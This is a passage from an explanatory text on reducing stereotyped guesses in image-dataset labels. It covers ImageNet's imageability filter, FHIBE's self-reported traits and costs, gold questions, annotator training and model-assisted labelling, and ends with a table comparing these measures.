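Crowdworkers then rated the remaining categories for imageability, a measure from psychology of how easily a word brings a picture to mind. They used a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues collected ratings for each category until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the mean of the earlier ones. This took an average of 8.8 ratings per category. They recommended training models only on categories that scored at least 4. "Skier" (4.50) passed, while "hobbyist" (1.20) and "bookworm"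 (3.77) did not.

| Stage | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without categories that scored below 4 | 158 | 133,697 |

The filter removes many of the labels that lead annotators to guess at a person's beliefs or status, but it also removes 89% of the images. It hardly affects the 1,000-class version of ImageNet that most researchers use, because that version has only three categories of people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver) and all three passed the filter.

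Imageability is also an imperfect test of what viewers can tell from a picture. "Daughter" scored 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's sister. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters thought of their own relatives. The filter would therefore keep some of the family relations that Flickr30K's annotators guessed.

A stereotype can also make a word easy to picture. Yang and colleagues treated "nurse" as an obvious 5, but a nurse in plain scrubs may look exactly like a doctor. They acknowledge a similar problem with "bridegroom", which scored 5.0 because people have a clear but culturally specific image of one. It would be better to measure how reliably people can tell from an ordinary photograph whether the label applies. They agree that this would suit image datasets better, but chose imageability because psychologists had an established way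 to measure it.

They also tested whether imageable categories are easier for a model to learn. A network trained on 143 of the safe categories was 63.8% accurate on those that scored at least 4 for imageability and 53.0% accurate on the others. But imageability explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between categories. The network did very well on "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of the pictures showed ancient objects instead of people. High accuracy on a category therefore doesn't show that the category describes something visible about people.

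This approach works for a fixed list of labels but is harder to apply to free descriptions, because "boss" can be a guess in one picture and justified by a desk sign in another.

### Asking the people in the photographs

Annotators don't have to guess a person's pronouns or ancestry if that person can report them. Sony AI's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark) uses this approach. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) paid people around the world to submit photographs of themselves and consent to their use, as described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. It is meant for testing models for bias, not for training them.

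The people pictured reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with details such as their hairstyle, pose and interactions with other people or objects. Hired annotators marked only what anyone could judge from the image, such as the outline of a body or the direction a head was facing.

Xiang and colleagues also limited what checkers could change. If a checker disagreed about something visible, such as eye colour, the dataset kept both answers. They told checkers not to review pronouns, nationality or natural hair colour. Otherwise, a checker who thought a person with long hair looked like a woman could have replaced the correct pronouns with wrong ones.

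Self-reported labels can also reveal a model's mistakes that perceived labels would hide. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit a stereotype, such as people with long hair who use "he". If annotators had judged gender from the photographs, some might have made the same mistake, and CLIP's answer would have counted as correct.

However, self-reports can include facts that a photograph doesn't show. Someone's pronouns may not be visible, for example, so a caption writer who leaves them out has made no error. FHIBE is therefore good for testing whether a model is right about a person, but not for testing whether a caption goes beyond the picture. Participants also reported whether they were biologically related to others in the photograph, which would settle many guesses about mothers and grandmothers, but Xiang and colleagues published this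 only as totals for privacy reasons.

#### What it cost

Xiang and colleagues paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and building the data platform. They rejected most of the images, so the total was about $74 per published image. That excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers, who spent at least part of their time on the project over two to three years. By comparison, the five descriptions of each Flickr8K photograph cost about ten cents in total, although the photographs were free.

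The reliability of self-reports also depends on the people who submit them. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because they suspected that the submitter was not the person pictured. They then searched the web for photographs of 400 of the remaining people and found photographs of 14 (3.5%), whom they also removed. Similar cases probably remain in the dataset, since the researchers searched for only a sample of the people in it.

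Xiang and colleagues suspect that generous pay gave some people a reason to submit photographs of strangers. The median payment to people who submitted photographs was 12 times the local minimum wage for the time involved, and the companies collecting the images paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. The images the researchers removed did show older people more often, but they could not establish anyone's motives.

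### Choosing, training and checking annotators

Many researchers try to improve labels by selecting annotators more carefully. This works for skills that a test can measure. Annotators who passed the Illinois group's language test wrote better English, but the test did not cover guesses about people. FHIBE's participants also had to pass a short English test, to make sure they could understand the consent form.

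#### Gold questions

Gold questions are items whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers mix them in with the real work and discard the answers of annotators who get too many wrong. Yang and colleagues used 20 gold questions to check the imageability ratings.

The researchers also used gold questions, whose correct answers they already knew, when crowdworkers labelled the perceived gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining ImageNet pictures. For each gold question, they divided the number of labels shared by the annotator's answer and the correct one by the number that appeared in either. They excluded annotators whose average score was below 0.5.

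This catches people who click at random, but it can miss a consistent mistake. If a picture shows one woman, the correct answer has three labels: her gender, skin colour and age group. An annotator who answers "male" and gets the rest right shares two labels with the correct answer, out of four distinct labels across both answers, and scores exactly 0.5. In pictures of one person, an annotator could therefore get every gender wrong and still pass.

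Researchers could avoid this by scoring each trait separately. They could also include pictures whose correct answer is "unsure", to find annotators who guess. But researchers write the gold answers, so a stereotype they share with the annotators will pass as correct.

Yang and colleagues collected labels for each picture until at least two annotators agreed and they made up at least half of those asked. Two annotators were enough for 70.8% of the pictures. This rule collects more answers when annotators disagree, but it stops if the first two make the same guess, even if that guess is wrong.

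#### Training and repeated review

Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images with seven trained annotators, who could ask questions in a group chat and receive revised rules. They point out that crowdsourcing usually requires complete instructions before the work begins. They also cite earlier evidence that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowdworkers' labels when categories are hard to tell apart. Training and review therefore help most with factual errors and inconsistent rules.

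However, members of a small team can share the same gaps in knowledge. All seven annotators had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the annotators may have misunderstood unfamiliar things, such as the abaya, a robe that many Muslim women wear. Reviewers from the same team are unlikely to notice such a mistake.

To measure how much annotations depend on who makes them, Xiang and colleagues had three suppliers each annotate the same 70 images three times. Agreement on body outlines and positions was above 90% both within and between suppliers. Agreement on traits such as hair type and pose was above 80% within a supplier but only about 70% between suppliers. Repeating the work within one company therefore makes labels look more reliable than they are.

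Higher pay often comes with these other changes, so its effect is hard to judge. The Illinois group doubled annotators' pay when it introduced the language test. Kamath and colleagues paid $15 an hour for all four sets of instructions, so pay can't explain the differences between them. They also gave a bonus to annotators who took longer than expected, but didn't announce it in advance so that annotators would still have the usual reasons to be brief. These projects don't show that fair pay reduces stereotyped guesses, though it is worth having for the annotators' sake.

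#### Help from models

Models can point out things that annotators overlook. In the first round of the ImageNet work, annotators saw up to five boxes proposed by one program and 20 category names proposed by another. Encouraged by the earlier test with GPT-4o, Volkov and colleagues replaced these in the second round with suggestions from newer multimodal language models. In that test, annotators accepted only about half of the model's corrections, so neither the model nor the annotators would have done as well alone.

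Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a model's suggestions can influence annotators' decisions. Asking annotators for their own answer before showing them the model's would reduce this risk, though it takes longer. It would also show how often they changed their minds.

Reviewing only the images where the model and the annotators disagree also fails when the model shares the annotators' stereotype, because both give the same wrong label and nobody looks at the image again. Model assistance is therefore better suited to finding missing objects and telling similar species apart than to making judgements about people.

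### Comparing the measures

The measures address different distortions, and their costs range from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands of dollars:

| Change | Distortion it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for specific information | Omissions | Longer captions, and possibly more guesses |
| Requiring longer captions | Omitted positions and numbers | Writing time |
| Hiding other people's answers | Stereotyped wording | Almost nothing |
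| Asking the same questions about everyone | Marking | Many more judgements about people |
| Boxing every person | Missing people | Relabelling by hand |
| Allowing "unknown" | Forced guesses about gender or age | Fewer usable labels |
| Removing categories | Guesses about belief, status and character | 89% of ImageNet's images of people |
| Self-reported traits | Wrong labels for identity | About $74 per published image in FHIBE |
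| Gold questions | Careless answers | Extra questions and discarded work |
| Training and repeated review | Errors of fact, inconsistent rules | Staff time, and rules that change midway |
| Suggestions from models | Overlooked objects, confusable categories | Annotators may defer to the model |

Some of these changes can improve existing datasets. Researchers can add boxes to old photographs, allow an "unknown" answer, remove categories, or collect new captions for COCO's images under better instructions. They can't realistically ask the people in COCO's Flickr photographs for their pronouns, so self-reported labels require new photographs.
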